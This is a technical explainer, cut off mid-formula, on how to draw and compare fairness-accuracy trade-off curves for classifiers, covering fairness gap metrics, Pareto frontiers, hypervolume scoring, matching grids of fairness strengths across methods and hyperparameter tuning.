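# Comparing Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Curves Across Methods: Hyperparameter Grids, Validation Splits and Repeated Random Partitions

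## What is a fairness-accuracy trade-off curve, and how is one drawn?

A fairness-accuracy trade-off curve shows how much accuracy a classifier loses as its developers make it treat groups of people more alike. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. An ordinary classifier may select members of one group far more often than members of another, or make more mistakes about them. A fairness method changes the data, the training or the outputs to reduce such differences. Most fairness methods have a parameter, the fairness strength, that sets how strongly the method acts to reduce them. To draw the curve, developers run the method at several fairness strengths, producing several classifiers, and plot the accuracy of each against the remaining difference between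 groups.

Researchers use these curves to rank methods. To rank a classifier with 84% accuracy against one with 81% accuracy and a smaller group difference, they must first decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in fairness. Two curves are sometimes easier to rank, because one may show a smaller group difference than the other at every level of accuracy.

### Measuring the difference between groups

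The fairness gap is the measured difference between groups on a chosen fairness metric, with zero meaning parity. Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. Each takes the value 0 or 1, and Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision.

Demographic parity means that both groups have the same selection rate, whatever the true labels. Its gap is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity and proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds instead. Equal opportunity concerns only people whose true label is 1: those who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The gap is the difference in true positive rates,

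|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)|.

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people whose true label is 0, so that false positive rates must match too. That leaves two differences where a curve needs one number. The software guide Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* takes the larger,

max over y in {0, 1} of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y)|,

while the Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* averages them.

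The choice of fairness measure matters a good deal. Suppose a firm screens 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 are qualified in group 1 and 30 in group 0. Its classifier picks 80% of the qualified applicants in each group (48 of 60 and 24 of 30), so the equal opportunity gap is 0. It also picks 8 of the 40 unqualified applicants in group 1 and 7 of the 70 in group 0. The equalized odds gap is therefore 0.10 using the larger difference, or 0.05 using the average. The selection rates are 56% and 31%, so the demographic parity gap is 0.25. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of ten fairness methods, divides each group's rate by the overall rate and takes the largest deviation from 1, which here gives 0.29 for demographic parity. The classifier's accuracy is 83.5% whichever measure is used.

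A perfect classifier would select 60 people from group 1 and 30 from group 0, for a demographic parity gap of 0.30. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their share of positive labels. A curve drawn for demographic parity must therefore slope on such data even if prediction is perfect. Under equal opportunity or equalized odds, the perfect predictor has no gap, so any slope comes from imperfect prediction.

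"Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased. Defrance and colleagues point out that when the evaluation labels are biased, removing bias from predictions almost inevitably lowers accuracy. One of their datasets holds both people's guesses about pupils' school results and the actual results, so they can train models on the guesses and evaluate them on the actual results. Most datasets have only one set of labels, so any flaws in those labels also affect the curve.

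### Where a method can intervene

Preprocessing methods change the data before training. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, shift each group's feature values towards a common distribution while keeping everyone's rank within their group. The repair amount sets the fairness strength, from 0 (data unchanged) to 1 (full repair). In their invented example of test scores, a woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank within their own groups, and full repair moves both to 625. Under their geometric version of partial repair, a repair amount of 0.5 would move them to 687.5 and 562.5.

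Inprocessing methods change the training, for instance by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) minimise the prediction loss plus λ times a smooth stand-in for the fairness gap, where λ is the fairness strength. They use a stand-in because the real gap jumps whenever a prediction flips, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly.

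Postprocessing methods change only the outputs of a trained model, usually by setting a separate decision threshold for each group on the model's scores. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses one such method, FairBayes, as a baseline. A tolerance δ controls how strongly FairBayes enforces fairness, and the algorithm searches for the smallest threshold shift that brings the demographic parity gap down to δ or below.

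These parameters are not on a common scale. Raising λ increases the pressure for fairness, while raising δ reduces it. For one method in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets, a bound of 0.05 permits a gap of up to 0.10.

### The basic recipe

The experimenter first divides the dataset at random into three parts: a training set for fitting models, a held-out validation set for choosing among the trained models, and a held-out test set for reporting the performance of the chosen models. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022), a paper on tuning models for several objectives at once, uses 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Some experiments use only training and test sets. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) splits four datasets into 75% training and 25% test examples.

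The next step is to choose a list of fairness strengths and produce one model for each. Feldman and colleagues raised the repair amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues' inprocessing method takes a tolerance for violations of the fairness constraint, which they varied from 0.001 to 0.1. Sakata and Fukuchi used ten values for every method.

For preprocessing and most inprocessing methods, each value requires a new training run, which can take a long time. On CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs, Sakata and Fukuchi needed about 76 minutes of training for one point on the curve of the inprocessing method EPO. They trained FairBayes once, in about 30 minutes, and adjusting its thresholds afterwards took a twentieth of a second. Some inprocessing methods also avoid repeated runs. Taufiq and colleagues train a single network that takes λ as an extra input, so they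 can vary λ after training.

The experimenter then measures the accuracy and the fairness gap of every model on held-out data and discards the dominated ones. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier. The same filter works with other performance measures. For example, *FairPOT* (2025) applies it to AUC, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

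The remaining models go on the plot, whose orientation varies from paper to paper. Sakata and Fukuchi put accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so good models are at the bottom right. Agarwal and colleagues plot classification error against constraint violation, so good models are at the bottom left.

### Six invented models

Suppose an inprocessing method with a penalty weight produces these six models.

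| Model | Fairness strength | Accuracy | Fairness gap | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 | frontier |
| B | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | frontier |
| C | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.15 | dominated by B |
| D | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | frontier |
| E | 3 | 0.78 | 0.03 | frontier |
| F | 10 | 0.76 | 0.03 | dominated by E |

Model C has lower accuracy and a larger gap than B, so B dominates it. Model F has the same gap as E but lower accuracy, so E dominates it. The frontier therefore consists of A, B, D and E. Increasing the strength of the fairness constraint did not always reduce the gap, and the procedure does not guarantee that it will.

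Researchers often score a whole frontier with one number, its hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area between the frontier and a fixed reference point. The reference point should be worse than any model of interest, such as an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.25. Each frontier model and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. The easiest way to compute it is to divide the area into strips, each covering a range of gaps. The height of each strip is set by the most accurate model whose gap is no larger than the low end of that range.

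| Range of gaps | Best model | Width | Accuracy above 0.70 | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| 0.14 to 0.20 | B | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.0084 |
| 0.08 to 0.14 | D | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.0066 |
| 0.03 to 0.08 | E | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |

The hypervolume is the sum, 0.0265. No model has a gap below 0.03, so that range adds nothing. The score is attractive because a set of points that dominates another always has a strictly larger hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, describes this guarantee as unique to this family of measures. A larger hypervolume does not imply dominance, however, since a frontier can have the larger area and still be worse in places.

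The hypervolume means little without its reference point. Moving the reference gap from 0.25 to 0.50 raises the hypervolume to 0.0640, with 70% of it in the strip that belongs to A, the model trained with no fairness pressure. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) gives a common rule, which is to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst frontier values, for example by a tenth of the range on each axis. Here that means an accuracy of 0.773 and a gap of 0.217. The hypervolume drops to 0.0079, and the share in the strip of E, the fairest model on the frontier, falls from 15% to 4%.

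Hypervolumes from papers with different reference points are therefore not comparable. Rankings within one experiment may depend less on the reference point. Sakata and Fukuchi tried 30 reference points and found the order of their five methods largely unchanged, though they used only four datasets.

Discarding dominated models also hides poor results that matter to a user who picks a fairness strength in advance, since that user might get C or F. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an "inverted" hypervolume, which is measured from the best corner of the plot and grows when a method produces poor models. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the inprocessing method FairBiNN beat their own method on the ordinary hypervolume, 0.888 to 0.858. But its inverted hypervolume was worse, 0.258 to 0.101, because some of its settings produced poor models.

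### Three things that share the name "curve"

In the table above, a user who insists on an accuracy of at least 0.80 can choose among A, B, C and D, and the smallest gap on offer is D's 0.08. Taufiq and colleagues define the best possible trade-off by putting the same question to a whole class of models H, such as all neural networks of a given design. For an accuracy level ψ,

τ*(ψ) = the minimum of gap(h) over all h in H, subject to accuracy(h) ≥ ψ.

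Accuracy and the gap are both defined over the entire population the data come from, not a sample. This curve depends on the population, the metric and the model class, but not on any fairness method.

A larger class of classifiers can only improve the curve, and the class of all possible classifiers gives the outer limit. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate that limit from the probability that each case is positive. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule predicts positive when that probability is at least 1/2. Under demographic parity, the best rule still uses thresholds, but it raises the threshold for the group with the higher selection rate and lowers it for the other group. If group 1 has the higher selection rate, and π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population,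 the thresholds are 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀). Here λ controls how far the thresholds move, and varying it traces the limit. With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4.

A second curve shows the population accuracies and gaps of the models that a particular method produces as its fairness strength varies. It can match the best curve for the model class but never beat it. It may fall short because, for example, training data are limited or the method uses a smooth penalty that only approximates the gap. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) similarly notes that learning methods trace a frontier over a restricted subset of decision rules. Such a frontier cannot show whether a less discriminatory rule exists outside that subset.

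Sharma and colleagues compared several methods with their estimated limit on synthetic data, images and the Adult census dataset. All the fairness methods had higher error than the limit at a given gap. The one algorithm with lower error, MIFPO, computes a different lower bound. Many of the methods had higher error than the limit even where no fairness constraint was active, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of overfitting. Part of a method's distance from the best curve may therefore be unrelated to fairness. On Adult, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the estimated limit is only as accurate as that model.

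A plot can only show estimates of these population curves, computed from a finite held-out set, and the estimates change when the set changes. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two draws of test data from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among criminal defendants. One of the two curves looked clearly worse for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. A reader who thought the curves came from two different methods would have concluded that one method was better.

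Besides sampling noise, the experimenter's choices can shift a plotted curve while the fairness method stays the same. The experimenter chooses the grid (the list of values to try for a parameter), the training settings (all other hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of trees) and the base model (the underlying predictor that the fairness method modifies). They also choose which data to use for selecting models, which random partition of the dataset to use, and how to average the curves from several partitions. A feature of a curve that comes from any of these choices, and not from the method, is an artefact.

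## Should every method get the same grid of fairness strengths?

Methods usually should not get the same grid, because a fairness strength of 0.1 can be severe for one method and have almost no effect in another. It is better to match methods on how many models each one contributes and what range of fairness gaps those models cover. This takes some care, because fairness strengths differ in unit, range and even direction.

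### What the numbers measure

| Fairness strength | Unit | Range | Fairer when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty weight | prediction loss per unit of penalty | 0 upwards, no limit | larger |
| Constraint tolerance | that of the constrained gap | 0 to the untreated model's gap | smaller |
| Adversary weight | prediction loss per unit of the adversary's loss | 0 upwards, no limit | larger, but not reliably |
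| Degree of data repair | share of the way to a common distribution | 0 to 1 | larger |
| Number of projection steps | a count | 0 to the number of feature dimensions | larger |
| Threshold tolerance | difference in rates between groups | 0 to the untreated model's gap | smaller |

An adversary is a second network that learns to predict people's group from the classifier's internal features. Training penalises the classifier when those predictions are correct, and the adversary weight sets the size of the penalty. Projection works on features that another model has already extracted. The projection method INLP fits a linear model that predicts the group, deletes the direction in feature space that this model uses, and repeats.

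Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints over fixed penalties in *Position*, point out that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own. It only sets the importance of one term relative to another, and the terms may have different units. If a developer measures the gap in percentage points instead of fractions, the penalty becomes 100 times larger, so the weight must be 100 times smaller to produce the same model. A tolerance does have a unit, so 0.05 on selection rates means five percentage points for any method that defines the gap the same way.

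The scales can differ greatly between methods. Cano Córdoba (2025), in the thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, tuned several inprocessing methods by hand. The weights tried ranged from 10 to 500 for HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence on the group, and from 0.01 to 0.5 for Prejudice Remover, which penalises the information that predictions carry about the group. Cano Córdoba remarks that comparing the parameters of different algorithms "is not informative".

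Even within one method, the same fairness strength can have different effects on different datasets. Cano Córdoba used a weight of 1 throughout for DiffDP, a method that adds the demographic parity gap to the training loss. With gender as the group, the gap fell from 16 percentage points to 0.2 on the Adult census data, but only from 16 to 12 on COMPAS. Projection counts have a similar problem. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, ran INLP for 100 steps on all their datasets. The number of steps was 4% of the 2,304 feature dimensions in their tweet data, but more than the total of 62 dimensions in their bank marketing data.

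Adversary weights are the hardest to put on a grid. In *FFB*, a 2023 benchmark of inprocessing methods with 45,079 experiments, Han, Chi and colleagues found that the fairness strength generally controlled the trade-off, except in adversarial debiasing. Cano Córdoba later ran the adversarial method LAFTR at one fixed setting, and its demographic parity gap was larger than the untreated model's in two of seven comparisons. But when Shi and colleagues searched over the adversary weight on two text datasets, the adversarial method CFair-EO reached the smallest gaps of any method on one of them. An adversarial method can evidently do well at some weights, so it probably needs a denser grid than a method whose gap falls steadily as the strength rises.

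### Two penalties on one curve

A small invented example shows how much damage a shared grid can do. Suppose the most accurate classifier has a fairness gap of 0.2, and reducing the gap to d costs (0.2 − d)² in accuracy. Removing the gap entirely therefore costs 0.04, or four percentage points. Method A penalises the gap and method B penalises its square:

A minimises (0.2 − d)² + λd,

B minimises (0.2 − d)² + λd².

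Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the gap each method reaches. For A, −2(0.2 − d) + λ = 0, so d = 0.2 − λ/2 until λ reaches 0.4, and d stays at zero for larger λ. For B, −2(0.2 − d) + 2λd = 0, so d = 0.2/(1 + λ).

| λ | Gap, A | Accuracy cost, A | Gap, B | Accuracy cost, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.195 | 0.0000 | 0.198 | 0.0000 |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.0025 | 0.182 | 0.0003 |
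| 1 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.018 | 0.0331 |

All eight models lie on the same true curve, so neither method is better at any gap. But the plots look different. A's curve has no points between gaps of 0.15 and 0, and two of its four runs produce the same model. B's curve has points at 0.1 and 0.018, so a reader might conclude that only B offers useful compromises.

The hypervolume turns this impression into a ranking. With the reference point at an accuracy loss of 0.05 and a gap of 0.25, B scores 0.0081, about a quarter more than A's 0.0064. On the grid 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, A reaches gaps of 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, while B's gap only falls from 0.182 to 0.143. A then scores 0.0086 and B 0.0053. Both methods used the same grid each time, and the choice of grid determined which one ranked higher.

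To compare methods A and B properly, an experimenter has to give them different values of the fairness strength λ. A reaches gaps of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while B reaches the same gaps at λ = 0.33, 1 and 3. With these settings the two methods produce the same models, and the apparent advantage disappears. A reaches a gap of exactly zero at λ = 0.4, but B doesn't reach zero at any finite λ.

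The spacing of a grid matters as well as its range. Shi and colleagues put a weight α on prediction and 1 − α on fairness, and searched α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Dividing their objective by α gives a fairness penalty weight of (1 − α)/α, so even steps in α become uneven steps in the penalty weight, which falls from 9 to 4 between the first two values and from 0.25 to 0.11 between the last two. When the scale of a penalty weight is unknown, values in equal ratios, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, are a sensible start, though only a start, because they cover several orders of magnitude in a few runs.

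### Points that no penalty weight can reach

Some holes in a curve do not come from the grid. Suppose three models are available:

| Model | Error | Fairness gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.20 | 0 |

Suppose models P, Q and R have errors of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.20 and fairness gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0. All three are on the Pareto frontier, since each reduction in the gap increases the error. A penalty method picks the model with the smallest error + λ × gap. Q beats P only if λ is above 0.4 and beats R only if λ is below 0.1, so no λ selects Q. The penalty method switches from P to R at λ = 0.25, however fine the grid. A method that minimises error subject to a gap of at most 0.10 does select Q, because P is ineligible and Q has a lower error than R.

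On a plot of error against gap, Q lies above the straight line from P to R. Ramirez and colleagues state the general rule that a fixed penalty reaches only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, while a constraint can reach every Pareto-optimal point. Their example minimises cos x while keeping sin x small, for x between 0 and π/2. The possible outcomes form a quarter circle. Minimising cos x + c sin x gives x = π/2, where sin x is largest, for any c below 1, and x = 0, where cos x is largest, for any c above 1. With the constraint sin x ≤ ε, the solution is x = arcsin ε, and varying ε traces the whole arc.

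It is less clear how often this matters for fairness. The result concerns exact minimisers, and neural network training does not guarantee one. Randomisation, where it is acceptable, also removes the problem. A classifier that uses P for a randomly chosen half of people and R for the other half has an expected error of 0.175. If P and R are measured on demographic parity and P's difference between groups does not change sign, the randomised classifier's gap is 0.10, so it beats Q. Deciding partly by lottery would be unacceptable in many applications, such as lending, and there the missing points are a limitation of the penalty method. A plot that compares the penalty method with a constrained method should show that limitation.

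Constraints also make it easier to reach a chosen target than penalty weights do. Ramirez and colleagues describe a task in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight by repeatedly halving the search interval took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method could solve the problem in one. They illustrate the constrained alternative with the Lagrangian approach, which starts from an ordinary penalty but adjusts its weight during training, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when the model satisfies the constraint by a margin. In a test where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, this approach met the target over a wide range of step sizes, while no fixed weight in the sweep did.

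Constraints may still not suit every curve. In *Position*, Ramirez and colleagues argue for them when requirements are not negotiable, but accept that penalties may suit a quantity that is one objective among several. A trade-off curve describes something close to the second case. Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, and a model that meets its constraint on the training data may violate it on new data. On the quarter circle, the Lagrangian approach worked only with a suitably damped rule for updating the weight.

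### When the strength controls something other than the plotted gap

Defrance and colleagues chose a separate grid for each method in their ABCFair benchmark, published in workshop proceedings in 2025. They gave each of ten methods five standard fairness strengths on its own scale. For ACSPublicCoverage, a US census task of predicting who has public health insurance, they added two to six more strengths per method by hand.

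| Method | Kind of strength | Standard values | Added values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Repairer | degree of repair | five from 0.1 to 1 | six from 1.3 to 5 |
| LAFTR | adversary weight | five from 0.001 to 1 | one at 0.0001 and five from 2 to 10 |
| Fairret KL | penalty weight | five from 0.001 to 3 | five from 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Error Parity | threshold tolerance | five from 0.005 to 0.3 | five from 0.00001 to 0.001 |

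Fairret KL and Error Parity received the same five added values, with opposite effects. A value of 0.00001 applies almost no fairness pressure as Fairret KL's penalty weight but requires near-perfect parity as Error Parity's tolerance. Error Parity's largest tolerance, 0.3, had no effect when there were only two groups, because the untreated model's selection rate for each group was within 11% of the overall rate, so the two rates could not have differed by more than 0.22.

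Defrance and colleagues added strengths to fill their results tables. Each entry is a method's best performance at any strength that kept its fairness violation below a limit, so an extra strength can fill an empty cell or raise an entry, but never lower one. Data Repairer got six extra strengths, and Prevalence Sampling, a resampling method, got two. These uneven additions probably matter little where all the entries are nearly equal, as many are, but they make small differences hard to trust. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the tables need many strengths and leave a more efficient search to future work.

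Their results also show a problem that no grid can solve. A classifier can output hard decisions (yes or no) or soft scores between 0 and 1. Defrance and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness on the decisions, and AUROC (another name for AUC) and fairness on the scores. The next table gives the results for two groups at the loosest fairness limit.

| Method | Accuracy on hard decisions | AUROC on soft scores |
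| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated model | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| Error Parity | 78.9% | 69.5% |
| Fairret KL | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 72.3% | 71.1% |

Error Parity, a postprocessing method, matches the untreated model on decisions but falls almost 12 points behind on scores. Fairness cannot explain the drop, because at its loosest limit the method is about as unfair as the untreated model. A likelier explanation is that thresholding leaves only zeros and ones to rank. For such outputs, AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and the ranking within each class of decision is lost.

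Methods that work on scores can fail in the opposite way. Suppose half of group 1 scores 0.8 and half scores 0.2, while a quarter of group 0 scores 0.8 and the rest score 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap in soft scores is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. When Defrance and colleagues considered several attributes side by side and measured hard decisions, only Error Parity and Exponentiated Gradient, which both work on hard decisions, met the two tighter limits. Raising a penalty on scores may do little to reduce the gap on the plot, and an experimenter who keeps extending the grid may be adjusting the wrong parameter.

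The formula for the gap can differ too. Error Parity's tolerance limits the difference between rates, but ABCFair plots the largest deviation from the overall rate, divided by that overall rate. For two groups of equal size with selection rates of 22.5% and 27.5%, the difference is 0.05 and the relative deviation is 0.10. With rates of 47.5% and 52.5%, both are 0.05. Before choosing any grid, it helps to write down what each method's strength controls, on which output and for which fairness metric, and compare that with the plot's axis.

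### Ways to match the grids

Using the same values for every method is simple and prevents anyone from choosing values that favour one method. It is the right choice for comparing variants of one method that use the same penalty on the same scale, for example when testing whether a change to the training procedure helps. It is a poor choice for comparing methods with different penalties, as methods A and B show.

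Giving every method the same number of points is easier to defend. When each point is a training run, it equalises the compute used to trace each curve. It also stops a method from scoring higher just because its curve has more points. In the example, four evenly spread points give a hypervolume of 0.0086, while the complete curve, with infinitely many points, gives 0.0098. Most comparisons need equal counts, but equal counts are never enough on their own because they don't control where the points fall. In the example, two of A's four points gave the same model.

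The most direct approach is to match the range of achieved gaps. The experimenter picks target gaps, such as 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and searches for the strengths at which each method reaches them. The curves then show how much accuracy each method loses at the same level of fairness, which is usually what the reader wants to know. Sakata and Fukuchi did this for a network that takes the penalty weight as an input. They measured its gap at λ = 0, spread ten targets between that gap and zero, and found a weight for each by binary search on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 10. The search took little compute because the network needed no retraining. With an ordinary penalty method, every step of the search is another training run, and if each target took seven runs, as in the sparsity example, ten targets would take 70. Binary search also assumes that the gap falls steadily as the weight rises,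 which is doubtful for adversarial methods. Some methods cannot reach every target. The preprocessing methods in ABCFair had difficulty reaching the lowest limits even at very high strengths, and such failures belong in the results.

If all the methods accept a tolerance, they can use the same one. A tolerance corresponds directly to a requirement an organisation might set, and the results show how closely each method keeps to it on new data. But the methods must define the tolerance the same way, and penalty methods have none unless the experimenter adds a scheme such as the Lagrangian approach, which changes the method under test. In any case, the plot should show the gap each model achieved, which may be quite different from the gap requested.

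A coarse grid leaves holes in the trade-off curve, so it helps to refine the grid where neighbouring points are far apart. For method A, the hole lies between λ = 0.1 (a gap of 0.15) and λ = 1 (no gap). The geometric midpoint, λ = 0.316, gives a gap of 0.042, and the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.316 gives 0.111, so two extra runs are enough to show the middle of the curve. Researchers may refine only the curve they care about, usually their own method's, but a rule fixed in advance removes most of that risk. For example, the rule could add a midpoint wherever two neighbouring gaps differ by more than 0.03, for every method, up to 12 runs each. The limit also reduces the number of runs wasted on holes that a penalty cannot fill.

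The ends of the grid need a similar check, because if the strongest setting gives the best result, a stronger one might be better still. On the bank marketing data, Shi and colleagues selected α = 0.1, the strongest fairness setting in their grid, so the best value may be lower. A few more runs with smaller values would show whether it is. Under demographic parity, the grid can stop where the classifier gives everyone the same decision. The gap there is zero, and any method strong enough to produce that classifier can reach it, so further points don't measure the method's quality.

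Shi and colleagues' experiments also show that an otherwise careful protocol can have unequal grids. They used the same selection rule for every method, choosing the candidate with the smallest average of two fairness gaps, provided its accuracy was at least 95% of the untreated model's. They tried nine values of α for their own method, but on CelebA the two adversarial methods each had one fixed adversary weight. When the task was to predict which faces people had labelled attractive, with gender as the group, the new method had a true positive rate gap of 2.9 points, against 7.8 and 8.4 for the adversarial methods, and slightly higher accuracy. A larger adversary weight might have removed that difference, or it might have ruined accuracy. We can't tell which from one weight per method, so the result supports the new method less than the size of the difference suggests.

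For methods that need retraining, a reasonable procedure is to run each method on a coarse logarithmic grid suited to its own scale, extend the grid until the gap stops falling, and then refine it towards a common set of target gaps. Every method should get the same total number of runs. Fairness strengths must be chosen on data other than the test set, and the paper should list every value tried, including those that produced no point on the frontier. Training settings need their own search, and how to share that effort is a separate problem.

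### Classifiers whose trade-off is set after training

Grids take a lot of compute because each fairness strength requires retraining the model. Some recent methods avoid this. Sakata and Fukuchi's 2026 method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains one model and then sets the trade-off by moving a threshold for each group. FairBayes already worked this way, but GFB adds a training stage so that moving the thresholds loses less accuracy.

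The idea rests on a formula for accuracy. Let η be the probability that a person's true label is positive. The fairest rule moves each group's threshold on η away from 1/2. Relaxing the tolerance δ moves the thresholds back, and this changes the decision only for people whose η lies in the interval crossed. Sakata and Fukuchi show that

accuracy at tolerance δ = accuracy at tolerance 0 + the average of |2η − 1| over the people whose decision changes, counting everyone else as zero.

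If the fairest rule rejects someone with η = 0.6, that decision is right with probability 0.4. Once the threshold drops below 0.6, the rule selects this person and is right with probability 0.6, a gain of 0.2, which equals |2 × 0.6 − 1|. If many people have η close to the fairest threshold, even a slight relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy.

GFB therefore learns a transformation of the features that bunches scores near the fairest threshold. During training, an inner level fits the predictor to the transformed features as accurately as possible, while an outer level adjusts the transformation to reduce a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the distance between the relevant scores and the fairest threshold. After training, GFB sets its thresholds exactly as FairBayes does.

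On CelebA, GFB took about 20 minutes longer to train than FairBayes, and its thresholds were just as quick to adjust. At the training times Sakata and Fukuchi report, a ten-point curve would take about 6 hours with FairBiNN and about 13 with EPO. The curves that were faster to produce were not generally worse. GFB had a higher average hypervolume than FairBayes on all four datasets, with the largest lead on CelebA (0.820 to 0.726) and the smallest on Adult (0.801 to 0.785). It also beat EPO on three datasets and was level with it on COMPAS, where the difference of 0.003 is far smaller than the variation between runs. FairBiNN scored higher than GFB on UTKFace and COMPAS.

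The grids help to explain FairBiNN's results. Every method had ten settings, but only the threshold methods and the network with an adjustable penalty weight had settings spread over a chosen range of gaps. EPO's settings were evenly spaced directions between pure accuracy and pure fairness, which need not produce evenly spaced gaps. On UTKFace and COMPAS, FairBiNN's curve extended to smaller gaps than GFB's, which raised its hypervolume, but GFB was often at least as accurate within the range that both covered. A longer grid would probably not have helped GFB, whose tolerances already ran down towards zero, so FairBiNN's smaller gaps look like a real advantage for users who need them. Model selection favoured the threshold methods on a plot scored by hypervolume, because Sakata and Fukuchi chose the trained models for GFB and FairBayes by hypervolume on validation data, but chose EPO's by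 its training objective.

A method like GFB can produce a thousand points as easily as ten. In a hypervolume comparison, it should contribute only as many points as each of the other methods, or its denser curve will give it an advantage. The ability to pick any tolerance without retraining is still worth reporting as a saving in computing time. GFB is also narrower than the retrained methods in some respects. It handles only two groups and two classes, covers demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, and uses group thresholds that require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision.

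## How much tuning should each method receive?

Each method in a comparison, as well as the untreated model, should get its own search over training settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size, with the same number of trials. A value that suits one method may suit another badly. Many experimenters still use one value for every method, which saves computing time and looks even-handed, but the plotted curves can then differ for reasons unrelated to how the methods handle fairness.

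### Training settings change the fairness gap by themselves

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained thousands of models on the Adult census data, each with a different configuration. One model scored 44.8% higher on fairness than the most accurate model, and its accuracy was 0.8% lower. Their search also varied the type of model and the sampling of the training data, so part of that difference may come from resampling, which is close to a preprocessing method.

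Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm From Vision to LVLMs*, isolated the effect better by changing one setting of an untreated image classifier at a time. On Facet, a set of photographs in which the task is to tell whether a person's face is visible, they compared optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights during training. Accuracy was almost the same with SGD (67.6%) and AdamW (67.5%), but the difference in accuracy between men and women was 4.3 points with SGD and 6.8 points with AdamW. The standard deviation between runs was about 1.1 points for both optimisers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images grouped by the patient's age, switching from SGD to Adam cut the demographic parity gap from 17.8 to 12.3 points but lowered AUC from 88.4% to 86.5%, the same kind of trade that a fairness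 method makes. Results on this dataset varied much more between runs.

To find out which settings matter most, Tan and colleagues measured how far results spread across four optimisers, six batch sizes and four network depths. Across five measures and seven datasets, the optimiser caused the largest spread in 23 of the 35 cases. Starting from pretrained weights generally raised accuracy but had mixed effects on the gap, and the usual form of weight decay mostly had little effect. They recommend focusing tuning on the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights. This advice is sensible for image classifiers, but it rests mainly on untreated models, and a fairness method can be sensitive to a setting that hardly affects an untreated one.

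Some researchers have used the hyperparameter search itself to make models fairer. Fair Bayesian Optimization, which Perrone and colleagues proposed in 2020, favours configurations that look promising and likely to meet a fairness limit. It handles one limit at a time, as Cruz and colleagues point out, so a user doesn't learn how much accuracy they would lose under other limits.

Their own method, Fairband, looks for a range of trade-offs. It starts many configurations on a small part of the training data, keeps the best third, gives the survivors three times as much data, and repeats. A typical sequence starts with 81 configurations on about 1% of the data and ends with one configuration on all of it. The score for each configuration is

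α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness,

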